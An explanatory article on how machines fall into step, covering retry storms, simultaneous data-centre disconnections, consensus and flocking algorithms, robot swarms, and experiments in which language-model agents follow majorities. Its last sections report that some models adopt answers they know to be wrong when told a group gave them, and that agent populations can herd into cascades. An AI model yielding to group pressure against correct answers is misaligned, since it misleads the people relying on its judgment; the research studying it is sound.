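### Retry storms and the 50.2 hertz problem

The clearest example of a common cause is the time of day, which can synchronise computers without their influencing one another. Floyd and Jacobson cite network traffic that peaked on the hour and half-hour, and users who all fetched the latest weather map from Colorado every hour on the hour.

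An outage can align machines in the same way. In an early version of the Sprite operating system, client computers checked with a shared file server every 30 seconds. When the server recovered from a failure or a busy period, many clients began their recovery procedures together. They also waited the same length of time before trying again, which substantially delayed the recovery. Engineers now call this a retry storm.

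Suppose 1,000 clients each need one answer from a server that can give 50 a second. A client gives up on an attempt after 5 seconds and tries again 30 seconds after that attempt began. If the first attempts arrive evenly over 30 seconds, the server answers them all in about 30 seconds. If they all arrive at once after an outage, it answers 250 before the others give up, is idle for 25 seconds and then receives the remaining 750 requests together. The last client gets its answer after about 95 seconds. The outage and the identical waiting times are a common cause that brings the clients together. Feedback keeps them together, because overcrowding makes attempts fail and the clients that failed all retry at the same time. A random wait before each retry, which programmers call jitter, breaks the pattern.

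German solar power had a similar problem, caused by a threshold instead of a timer. The grid's frequency is normally 50 hertz, and it rises when generators supply more power than customers use. German connection rules once required small solar installations to disconnect immediately if the frequency passed 50.2 hertz. This was a reasonable precaution for a single rooftop, but once rooftops supplied a large share of the country's power, crossing the threshold on a sunny day could have disconnected enough generation at once to turn a surplus into a shortage.

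Almost all of that danger came from the shared threshold. Each installation that disconnects lowers the grid frequency, so if the installations had responded one after another, the early disconnections would have reduced the need for others to disconnect. With an identical threshold, they would all disconnect before this negative feedback could take effect. Later German rules required solar installations to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, and many owners had to change the settings of existing equipment.

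### Data centres that leave the grid together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia, and data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, investigated. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centres' own controls, not the utility's equipment, had disconnected them all.

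When a line fails, automatic switches cut it off and then reconnect it, in case the fault was temporary. This fault was permanent, so the repeated attempts produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Data centres bridge such dips with batteries or flywheels, and many are designed to return to the grid almost at once. But systems at some sites also counted the dips, and three within a minute typically moved a site to backup power until a person reconnected it. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

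The data centres disconnected together almost entirely because they shared the same settings and received the same signal. A single data centre with the same control would have disconnected at the third dip even if every other site had stayed connected. The disconnections raised the voltage to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to bring it down, but NERC reports no further disconnections as a result.

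Feedback played a larger part on 22 July 2026, when another line in northern Virginia failed. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* gives preliminary findings from the regional grid operator, PJM, and the local utility, Dominion. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. On these figures, about a quarter of the loss came from data centres reacting to a disturbance that other data centres had caused. PJM puts the overall drop at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event it has experienced. Its operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes.

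POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by the Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia, argues that no individual setting was wrong. It makes sense for a data centre to switch to a battery early, because switching costs almost nothing and losing power to its computers costs a great deal. But companies copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites reacted together. Savalia works for the industry and wants it to help write the new settings, but NERC's findings from 2024 support his account of the cause.

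### What the new rules require

Random variation would have helped less here than it does with routers. If data centres had switched at different voltages, say between 70 and 90 percent of normal, the 2024 dips would still have crossed every threshold. If each site had tolerated a different number of dips, the sites would still have disconnected, but their departures would have been spread over the later dips. Regulators have instead concentrated on ride-through, the ability to stay connected during brief disturbances.

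In May 2026, NERC issued seven voluntary "essential actions" for grid companies, which are set out in its *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). On 16 July, six days before the largest disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decided that voluntary timelines were too uncertain. Its order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), gave NERC until 31 December to file mandatory standards. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the draft standards would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. According to PJM, this first set will not include minimum ride-through requirements, which NERC should add in 2027.

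Regional rules are moving faster. Texas's requirements took effect on 1 August 2026, with exemptions for many sites already running or under contract by mid-November 2025. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) presents a plan under which large data centres could reduce their consumption during a deep voltage dip, but would have to return to more than 90 percent of the previous level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Dominion requires large customers to ride through at least six reconnection attempts, which rules out a control that disconnects after three. NERC and PJM both submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

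Reconnecting to the grid also needs coordination. NERC warned after the 2024 event that large blocks of demand could cause another disturbance if they reconnected without control. In early 2027, PJM plans to develop limits on how fast data centres may change their consumption.

Every device in these cases could meet its specification while the population failed. Savalia notes that a data centre's own records may show the event as a success, because its computers never lost power. Grid companies' planning studies also did not predict the losses that NERC has examined since 2022. NERC now asks planners to collect each site's protection settings and to identify, at least once a year, which single faults would make many sites disconnect at once.

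## How machines agree by averaging with their neighbours

The routers and data centres synchronised by accident, but engineers also get machines to agree on purpose. A simple way is for each machine to keep moving its own value towards those of its neighbours. The value may be a temperature reading, a share of a computing load or a direction of travel. Suppose a million sensors each hold a reading and can each communicate with only six others. No sensor can collect all the readings, but *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) explains how the network can still find their average.

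At each step, an agent adds up its differences from its neighbours and moves by a fraction $e$ of the total:

$$x_i(k+1)=x_i(k)+e\sum_{j\in N_i}\bigl(x_j(k)-x_i(k)\bigr)$$

Here $x_i(k)$ is agent i's value after k steps and $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours. Kuramoto's clocks follow nearly the same rule once they are close to synchronised, because the sine of a small difference is almost equal to the difference.

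For example, suppose three agents in a line, A, B and C, have values 0, 3 and 9, and $e$ is 1/3. A and C each receive only B's value. In the first step, B's differences from A and C are −3 and +6, which add up to 3, so B moves up by 1/3 of that, which is 1.

| Step | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 4 | 5.33 | 2.67 |

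The gap shrinks by a third at every step, and all three values approach 4, the average of the starting values. They cannot agree on any other value, because whatever one agent gains from a neighbour, that neighbour loses, so the total stays at 12.

The fraction $e$ must not be too large. For example, two agents with $e$ = 1 would swap values for ever. Olfati-Saber and colleagues prove that the rule works in any connected network if $e$ is less than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any agent has.

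In another common version, each agent replaces its value with the plain average of its own and its neighbours' values. The three agents then agree on about 3.86 instead of 4. B has two neighbours, so its starting value counts for one and a half times as much as A's or C's. Agents can therefore agree on a number slightly different from the one their designer wanted.

### What sets the speed

The speed of agreement depends on the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records which agents are neighbours. Each agent has a row containing its number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each neighbour and 0 elsewhere. For the three agents in a line it is

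$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

One step of averaging multiplies the list of values by $L$ and subtracts $e$ times the result from the original list. For some patterns of values, multiplying by $L$ only scales the pattern. The scaling factor is called an eigenvalue, written $\lambda$, and each step of averaging multiplies the pattern by $1-e\lambda$.

This matrix has the eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to complete agreement, which averaging doesn't change. The eigenvalue 3 corresponds to the pattern in which B differs from both ends, and with $e = 1/3$ that pattern vanishes in one step. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to the pattern in which A and C lie on opposite sides of B. Each step shrinks this disagreement to $1-\tfrac13\times1$, or two-thirds, of its previous size, which is the rate in the table.

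The second-smallest eigenvalue usually corresponds to the disagreement that lasts longest. Mathematicians call this eigenvalue the algebraic connectivity, and *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004) showed that it is directly related to the speed of agreement.

The arrangement of links can matter far more than their number. Olfati-Saber and colleagues compare two networks of 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each. In the first, the agents form a ring and are linked only to their nearest neighbours. In the second, some links go to random, distant agents instead, which can make the algebraic connectivity more than 1,500 times as large. With $e$ = 0.05, the slowest disagreement would take about 21,000 steps to fall to a tenth of its size on the ring, and about 13 steps with the random links.

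### Neighbours that come and go

Moving robots keep gaining and losing neighbours, and at any moment the group may be split into several disconnected pieces, but the robots can still reach agreement. For example, three robots A, B and C might start with the values 0, 3 and 9. A and B can communicate only at odd steps, B and C only at even steps, and each pair in contact adopts its average. The values become 1.5, 1.5 and 9 after the first step, then 1.5, 5.25 and 5.25 after the second. After four steps they are about 3.4, 4.3 and 4.3, although the three robots have never all been connected at once.

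Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, proved a general version of this for agents that average their headings. They divided time into consecutive stretches, none longer than a fixed limit, and showed that all the agents end up with the same heading if the links that appear during each stretch would together connect the whole group. Li and Wang, in *Multi-agent coordination using nearest-neighbor rules*, later removed the limit by showing that the agents still reach agreement if, from any moment onwards, future links would together connect the whole group.

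The proofs assume that the agents keep meeting, without showing that they will. Jadbabaie and colleagues deliberately ignore how the agents' positions determine who hears whom, and they point out that an agent that starts too far away may never have a neighbour. They also leave out random errors and average headings as ordinary numbers, so the average of 350 degrees and 10 degrees is 180 degrees, almost opposite to the direction in which both agents are moving.

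### Flocks and noise

Each agent in Craig Reynolds's simulated flock follows three rules. One is to match its neighbours' velocity, which means averaging their speed and direction. The other two are meant to keep agents from colliding or scattering, which can happen even when they share a heading. *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) gives avoiding collisions the highest priority. Reynolds wanted to spare animators from drawing every bird's path, but writing the rules gave him only indirect control, and he complained of spending a lot of time trying to get flocks to move as he intended.

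In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues reduced flocking to alignment and added noise in *Novel Type of Phase Transition in a System of Self-Driven Particles*. Their agents all move at the same constant speed. At each step, an agent takes the average direction of every agent within a fixed distance, including itself, and then turns by a random angle. The directions are averaged as arrows rather than numbers, which avoids the problem with 350 and 10 degrees. The noise level is the width of the range of random angles, so a noise of 1 radian means a turn of up to half a radian either way. As in Kuramoto's model, the order parameter is the length of the average of all the agents' arrows.

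When there was little noise and the agents were crowded, they all came to move in one direction, which nobody had chosen. When they were sparse, they formed separate groups going different ways. The common direction weakened as the noise rose, and Vicsek and colleagues estimated that in a very large population it would disappear at a noise of about 2.9 radians, where an agent may turn up to 83 degrees off course at every step. A flock can tolerate errors nearly that large because they partly cancel when agents average over their neighbours. The estimate applies to one density, which Vicsek and colleagues give as 0.4 agents per unit of area. However, the populations and areas they list for their main simulations give a density of about 4.

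*Onset of collective and cohesive motion* showed that order disappears abruptly at the critical point, not smoothly as Vicsek and colleagues had believed. The change had looked smooth because the simulated populations were too small. The largest in 1995 had 10,000 agents, while Ginelli (2015), in *The Physics of the Vicsek Model*, reports simulations with tens of millions. Ginelli also explains that many details, such as a weak repulsion between agents or slightly varying speeds, make no difference to the large-scale behaviour.

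The jump also occurs when agents align with a set number of nearest neighbours, however far away, instead of with everyone within a fixed distance. *Fluctuation-Induced First Order Transition to Collective Motion* (2024) simulated such agents and found that, in large enough populations, order first appeared as dense bands of aligned agents travelling through the rest, which is typical of an abrupt change. A different way of choosing neighbours produced no visible bands, possibly because the simulated populations were too small.

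This matters to anyone who tests a small flock before building a large one. As the sensors got worse, the small flock would lose its common direction gradually, which gives some warning, but the large one could lose it all at once.

### A thousand robots on a table

Real robots have faults that simulations tend to leave out, such as motors that stick. In 2014 a team at Harvard tested how well local rules could cope with such faults, using 1,024 small robots called Kilobots. A Kilobot moves by vibrating and exchanges infrared messages with others up to 10 centimetres away. It can measure the distance to a neighbour but not the direction.

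The Kilobots had to arrange themselves into a given shape. They also relied on numbers passed between neighbours, but they did not average them. Four specially programmed "seed" robots marked where the shape should begin. The seeds sent out a number that rose by one each time a robot passed it on, so every robot learned how many links separated it from the seeds. Robots on the outer edge of the crowd could tell by comparing these numbers that they were free to leave. They set off at random times to avoid blocking each other and moved around the edge of the group to the seeds.

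A robot could work out its position by measuring its distance to three others whose positions were known. It then kept moving along the growing structure until it was inside the shape. It stopped when it was about to leave the shape again or when it reached a stationary robot with the same number, so the shape filled up in layers.

The full swarm built two shapes, each in about 12 hours, and nobody had to recharge, reprogram or rescue a robot. Eleven trials with fewer robots also succeeded. An important reason was that robots could use their neighbours to detect their own faults. A robot with a stuck motor cannot directly sense that it has stopped, but it can detect that its distance from its neighbours is no longer changing as it should. It can then restart its motors or signal the others to go around it. Smaller errors in position remained and slightly warped the finished shapes.

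People gave every robot the same program and a picture of the shape, packed the robots together and placed the seeds. The robots determined only which of them would go where, and by what route.

### Drones outdoors

Outdoor flocking is harder because drones cannot stop to correct a mistake. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) presented ten drones that flocked, followed a target and flew in formation without a central computer. Each drone ran its own control program and found its position by satellite. The designers tuned the rules to tolerate errors, delays and short radio range.

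In *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments* (2020), drones flocked by sight. Each drone detected the others with its own cameras and processed the images on board, and the drones did not share their positions. The experimenters recorded 30 minutes of flight without a collision. But people placed the drones about 2.5 metres apart, and the flocking program took over only after all of them had taken off together and climbed to two metres. The experimenters also tested set routes, including a straight line and a circle.

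Recent flights still mix local rules with central equipment. *GO-Flock* (2025) tested nine drones in forests with trees and bushes of different sizes, and three or four got through a narrow gap between two trees. In the test with real hardware, six drones were real and three were virtual, and the forest existed only in a simulation. A workstation on the ground did all the computing and sent the drones their commands. Such a flight can show that the rules work, but not that the drones could coordinate without the workstation.

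An obstacle can also split a flock. In *Self-Healing Coordination in Cognitive Swarm Agents with Bloch-Type Perceptual Memory*, Beuria (2026) simulated drones whose response to each neighbour depended partly on how well the two had recently been aligned. After obstacles split the flock, these drones rejoined faster than drones that reacted only to current conditions. The designer still supplied the direction of travel, the range of heights and a corridor to stay in. Beuria warns against relying on the order parameter alone, because two halves of a split flock can fly in the same direction and score close to 1. He therefore also measured the share of drones in the largest connected group.

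### One agent that never changes

A serious weakness of averaging is that one agent that never changes its value can pull all the others to it. In the line of three agents, suppose C is stuck at 9 while A and B follow the rule. The values go from 0, 3 and 9 to 1, 4 and 9, then to 2, 4.67 and 9. After 20 steps A has reached 8.4, and both A and B eventually approach 9 whatever values they started with.

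Olfati-Saber and colleagues explain that a single agent that keeps its value unchanged brings all the others to that value, provided that the network is connected. Adding more honest agents would only delay this. If two such agents keep different values, the group never reaches agreement. With A fixed at 0 and C at 9, B would stay at 4.5.

C need not be malicious, since a jammed sensor has the same effect. The effect can also be useful. Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that a whole group will adopt the heading of one leader that ignores the others, which gives people one way to steer a swarm through a few of its members. For language models choosing between conventions, the comparable question is how large a committed minority must be to change the group's choice.

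As with the synchronised clocks that ran slow, close agreement does not reveal the problem, so an observer also needs to know the starting values.

### Ignoring the extremes

Agents can protect themselves from bad neighbours by discarding the values that differ most from their own. The best-known method is W-MSR (weighted mean subsequence reduced). Its designer first chooses F, the number of bad agents the method should withstand. Of the neighbours' values above its own, each agent discards the F highest, or all of them if there are F or fewer. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, then averages what is left with its own value (*r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, 2017).

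Suppose five agents all hear one another. Four are honest and start at 0, 2, 4 and 6, while the fifth is stuck at 100. With F = 1 and equal weights, every honest agent discards the 100. After one step the honest agents are at 3, 4, 4 and 4, and they then converge on 4. Under plain averaging, they would all have ended up at 100.

The true average of the honest agents was 3, so the protection reduces accuracy. Honest agents also discard some of one another's values, and a false value that lies between theirs may be kept. In a suitable network, the method guarantees that the cooperative agents agree on a value between their lowest and highest starting values. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) applies this guarantee to robots and counts a robot as non-cooperative whenever the values it shares do not come from the algorithm, whether the robot is faulty or hostile.

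The network needs many more links than plain averaging requires. In the line of three, with F = 1, A and C each discard B's value, and B discards both of theirs, so no machine's value ever changes.

*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that agents that discard extreme values may fail to agree even when each has many neighbours. Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, and each agent hears the other nine members of its own group and one partner in the other group. One group starts at 0 and the other at 10. Each agent hears only one value that differs from its own, discards it as extreme and keeps its own value. The two groups never agree, although every agent is honest and has ten neighbours.

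A property called r-robustness prevents such a deadlock. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) defines a network as r-robust if, for every pair of separate groups within it, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. That agent receives too many outside values to discard them all, so its own value changes and the deadlock ends.

If each honest agent has at most F bad neighbours, a (2F + 1)-robust network is enough for the honest agents to agree. When F is 1, that means a 3-robust network, which needs at least five agents. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that some 2F-robust networks fail, so the requirement cannot be relaxed in general. In return, agents need to know only their neighbours' values, whereas many earlier methods assumed that every agent knew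 the layout of the whole network. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, found that agents can agree with fewer links if they pass on values from further away.

The designer must still choose F in advance, which is difficult when the machines are identical. If the same fault left two of the five agents stuck at 100, each honest agent would discard only one of them and average in the other. A fault shared by every copy of a program could easily affect more agents than F allows for.

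## How language-model agents align by following the majority

Agents can average quantities such as headings or temperatures, but a choice between two message formats has no midpoint. Agents that must settle on one format can instead adopt whichever is more popular among the others, and many language models do this without being told to agree.

### A choice between two letters

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) gave ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families an arbitrary choice between two letters, k and z. In each group of agents, half started with k and half with z. A program picked one agent at random and sent it a list of all the other agents, under random names such as "X7v", with their current letters. The prompt called these agents friends and asked which opinion the agent wanted to support. The agent's reply became its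 new letter, and the program picked another agent. The agents had no memory, received no reward for agreeing and did not see their own current letter.

The options had to be meaningless because the models strongly favoured "yes" over "no", whatever the group did. They had slight preferences even between k and z, which the experimenters removed by swapping the two letters at random between steps.

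In groups of 50, each agent had about ten turns. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it in the turns allowed. In another trial with 150 Llama agents, the experimenters split the group into its two camps whenever it failed to agree and let each camp continue separately. The splitting went on until the groups were small enough to agree. One group of 25 agents agreed quickly.

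An agent in this experiment has no basis for choosing except the other agents' choices. In an interview with Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo calls the result conformity in its purest form. He expects that goals or rewards would make coordination easier, but warns against treating the result as evidence that agents can already collaborate on complex tasks. Agents can follow a majority without dividing labour or reasoning about what others intend.

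### The majority force

Call the two options A and B. The state of the group is the order parameter for two camps, now with a sign that shows which one leads:

$$m=\frac{N_A-N_B}{N}$$

It runs from −1, when everyone holds B, to 1, when everyone holds A. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at each value of m, and fitted the results with a single curve:

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left(\tanh(bm)+1\right)$$

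The S-shaped function tanh roughly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 and −1 when it is large. The fitted number b is the majority force. At b = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and at a very large b the agent always takes the more popular option.

De Marzo told Dolan that every model followed this law. In the 2025 preprint, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception, since it leaned slightly against small majorities. The law fit the other nine models well, and their curves differed only in b. Physicists use the same equation for a simple magnet in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

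Suppose that 30 of 50 agents hold A, so m is 0.2, and that b is 1.5. The next agent chooses A with a probability of 65 percent. Only 60 percent hold A at the moment, so A's majority tends to grow. It stops growing when the chance of choosing A equals the share of agents that already hold it, which is $(1+m)/2$. Setting the two equal gives the condition for a settled group:

$$m^*=\tanh(b\,m^*)$$

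An even split, m* = 0, always satisfies this equation. For a small majority, tanh(bm) is almost equal to bm, so the majority grows only if b is greater than 1. The critical value b = 1 plays the same role as the critical coupling in the Kuramoto model. Below it, any majority that appears by chance tends to fade.

| Majority force b | Chance of choosing A when 60% hold it | Larger camp once the group settles | Largest group likely to agree fully |
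|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% | – |
| 1 | 60% | 50% | – |
| 1.5 | 65% | 93% | about 20 |
| 2 | 69% | 98% | about 55 |
| 3 | 77% | 99.7% | about 400 |

The last column follows from a second threshold. Even an agent that receives a unanimous list sometimes picks the other option. According to the fitted curve, the chance of this is $1/(1+e^{2b})$, or nearly 5 percent when b is 1.5. One stray reply in twenty hardly disturbs a group of ten, but a group of a thousand would have about fifty strays in every round of a thousand turns and would almost never be unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues put the threshold for full agreement at about

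$$b_t\approx\frac{\ln N}{2}$$

At this value, about one agent strays per round. The threshold comes from comparing the gap between m* and 1 with the size of the group's random fluctuations. This derivation omits a constant of about 0.35, so the threshold is only approximate.

With b = 1.5 and 50 agents, m* is about 0.86, so 46 or 47 agents hold one letter and three or four hold the other. Because b is below the threshold for 50 agents, which is about 1.96, the group has a clear majority but only partial agreement.

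Above the threshold, even a large group agrees quickly. For example, 50 agents that always follow the majority might start with 25 holding A and 25 holding B. If the first agent picked holds A, its list shows 24 As and 25 Bs, because the list leaves out the agent's own letter. The agent switches to B, and from then on every list has a majority for B. The group agrees once the program has picked each remaining A agent, which takes about four rounds on average. A thousand such agents would need about seven, because the time grows with the logarithm of the group's size. Below the threshold, the expected time grows exponentially with the group's size, so in practice a large group never reaches unanimity.

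In this example, whichever agent is picked first determines the outcome, and its own letter loses. An observer could not predict the winning letter from anything about the agents or the options.

### How large a group can agree

In most of the models, the majority force weakened as the group grew, while the force needed for full agreement rose. The estimated limit is the group size at which the two meet, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The highest figures come from few trials, and GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

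The study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*. ScienceAlert reports the same limits from the published version and adds that GPT-4 Turbo's limit may exceed 1,000.

The limit rose steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. De Marzo and colleagues compare this with the finding that primates with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, live in larger groups. For people they use Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships a person can maintain. Their figure of about 200 is close to the trend for the models.

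*Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release from AlphaGalileo, goes further, concluding that language models are significantly more effective than people at reaching a shared solution. The experiment does not support that, because no people took part in it. Dunbar's number is itself disputed, and it measures something different from the agents' limit. *Network structures and collective behavior of AI agents*, a set of slides by Garcia, one of the experimenters, bases the argument for a human limit on remembering who is who and predicting how they will behave. The agents had no memory, and their names were random strings. Their limit is the longest list in which they can still identify and follow a majority.

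Researchers disagree about whether the models fail to read the list correctly or fail to follow its majority. De Marzo and colleagues asked the same models to name the more frequent letter in a sequence, without mentioning friends or opinions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hardly followed majorities, was right 80 percent of the time on nearly balanced lists of 501 letters. They concluded that the weak majority force came from the social wording of the prompt, not from poor counting.

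Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, explains the failure of larger groups differently. When he added the two totals to GPT-4o's prompt, its majority force no longer declined as the group grew. He infers that a small majority is hard to detect in a long list, and that the limit would disappear if agents received the count. The extra sentence also lengthened the prompt, and he did not control for that separately.

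Both accounts can be partly right. GPT-3.5 Turbo could count but did not follow the majority, while GPT-4o followed it more readily when it did not have to count. But counting cannot explain all the differences between models, because GPT-4 Turbo's limit was more than ten times as high as GPT-4o's even though it was no better at naming the more frequent letter. If Itkin is right about GPT-4o, a programmer could get a population that would otherwise split to agree by adding one line with the totals.

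### Newer models

The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, but several later tests use newer ones. Itkin gave six models the original prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 detected even slight majorities perfectly at every group size he tried, so their majority force was too large to measure. DeepSeek's majority force stayed at about 1.9, while that of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B declined.

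Itkin's size limits are not comparable with the earlier ones because he defines the limit as the size at which the force b falls to 1 and any majority disappears. This gives about 900 agents for GPT-4o instead of 80, and no limit for DeepSeek. With a force of 1.9, though, DeepSeek agents are unlikely to reach full agreement in groups larger than about 45. A thousand of them would settle with about 97 percent on one side and nearly 30 agents on the other. Which definition matters depends on the task. A 97 percent majority is enough for a vote, but a shared file format could fail if 30 agents use a different one.

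Itkin also found that every model followed a majority of three to one without error, however long the list. This does not fit the simple curve, which gives a 73 percent chance of following such a majority when b is 1. If he is right, a large group may have trouble starting to agree but will probably stay in agreement once it does.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models, among them GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several from the Qwen and Gemma families. They replaced the letters with 100 pairs of real positions, from "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" to "cats" and "dogs". The curve kept its shape but needed a second number, h, for the model's own preference:

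$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left(\tanh\left[b(m+h)\right]+1\right)$$

If h is 0.2 and b is 2, an agent that receives an evenly split list chooses A 69 percent of the time. A group that starts evenly split therefore drifts towards the option its model is biased towards, although a large enough initial majority for the other option can keep the group there.

In the three models tested at several group sizes, the majority force stayed steady or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. The decline with group size may therefore be a weakness of older models rather than a general law. However, the comparison is indirect because the options and wording changed. The experimenters also turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. Within each of three model families, the larger model usually had the stronger majority force.

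Every copy of a model shares the preference h, so agents can agree without influencing each other. If each of 50 agents ignored the list and chose renewable energy 95 percent of the time, m would still be about 0.9. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* shows the same difficulty in conversation. When pairs of agents discussed a topic, their opinions moved closer together for all the models except Grok. They usually moved towards a particular point for each topic, mostly within the first round, so the pairs were not simply meeting halfway.

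### Questions with a right answer

It is less clear whether more capable models conform more when one answer is correct. In work that Dolan describes, models compared the lengths of lines and made no mistakes when working alone. They began to give wrong answers after learning that a group had given them, and did so more often when the prompt described the group as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots. In slides, Garcia concludes from these tests that AI agents conform more than people.

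*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that models that solve a task reliably usually resist a wrong group. Six such models went along with the group 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for people in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, on which these tests are based. Each of the twelve models tested conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. The group's answer is more useful as evidence when a model is less certain, and a model choosing between k and z has no other evidence.

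Conformity also depends on how far the wrong answer is from the model's own. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all the tested models adopted wrong answers close to their own, but almost never distant ones. Ten other participants were often no more persuasive than five, whereas in the letter experiment the size of the majority is the deciding factor.

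*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an earlier study of eleven models in which all conformed but the larger ones were more independent. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found that telling a model a few people had casually mentioned a norm produced about as much conformity as an order from an executive. It also found no relation between capability and conformity in the eight models it tested. The majority force has therefore been shown to grow with capability only for choices that have no right answer. Following the majority is a sensible way to agree on such choices, and more capable models do it more consistently.

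### When the wording decides whether agents align

The fitted curve treats m as if agents perceived it directly, but a language model responds to a text. In the original experiment, two of five rewordings of that text gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve, although the most capable models changed little. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested the effect of the description itself in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, collecting 507,112 valid responses.

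Their agents had positions on a circle, like the clocks in the Kuramoto model, but a language model took the place of the sine function. Each of 17 agents received a description of where the others were relative to itself, and chose to advance, stay or move back. All the agents then moved at once:

$$x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)+\omega_i+K f_i(t)$$

Here $f_i$ is the choice, written as 1, 0 or −1, and K is how far a choice moves the agent. K was 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) at the stronger coupling and 0.08 radians (about 5 degrees) at the weaker one. Each agent also moved by a fixed amount $\omega_i$ of up to 3 degrees per step in either direction. The prompt contained no instruction to synchronise, and the agents had no memory of earlier steps.

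The experimenters described the same positions in three ways. One was a summary of six numbers. The first two described the average arrow of the other agents, and the other four captured patterns of two or three evenly spaced groups. The other two descriptions were histograms, which divided the circle into 24 equal slices and listed the share of agents in each. One labelled the slices by their centres and the other by their edges.

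Each combination had six runs of 100 steps, with matching starting positions. The table shows how many runs ended with an order parameter of at least 0.9.

| Description | GPT-5.4 mini, weaker coupling | GPT-5.4 mini, stronger coupling | Claude Haiku 4.5, weaker coupling | Claude Haiku 4.5, stronger coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical summary | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Histogram, slice centres | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
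| Histogram, slice edges | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The GPT agents that received slice edges often formed two groups on opposite sides of the circle. Their order parameter averaged only 0.38 at the weaker coupling, but, as with Huygens's opposed pendulums, a low value did not always mean disorder.

As a control, Ezaki and colleagues set the coupling to zero, so that the agents' choices no longer moved them. Runs with the same starting positions then followed exactly the same course under all three descriptions, which confirms that the agents' choices were the only difference between the simulations. Without coupling, the fastest and slowest agents drifted 10 radians apart over 100 steps, or more than one and a half laps, so being copies of the same model was not enough to keep the agents aligned here.

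A running population also creates its own inputs, so once two populations begin to diverge, their agents receive different positions as well as different descriptions. To isolate the effect of the description, the experimenters took 48 fixed states from the GPT runs and presented each one in all three forms. They compared the probabilities of advancing, staying and moving back on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Changing the description shifted GPT's probabilities by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.09 for repeating the same description. GPT's probabilities differed by 0.29 between the two histograms, although both contained the same shares, so lost information cannot fully explain the effect. Claude and Gemini also responded differently to different descriptions of the same state.

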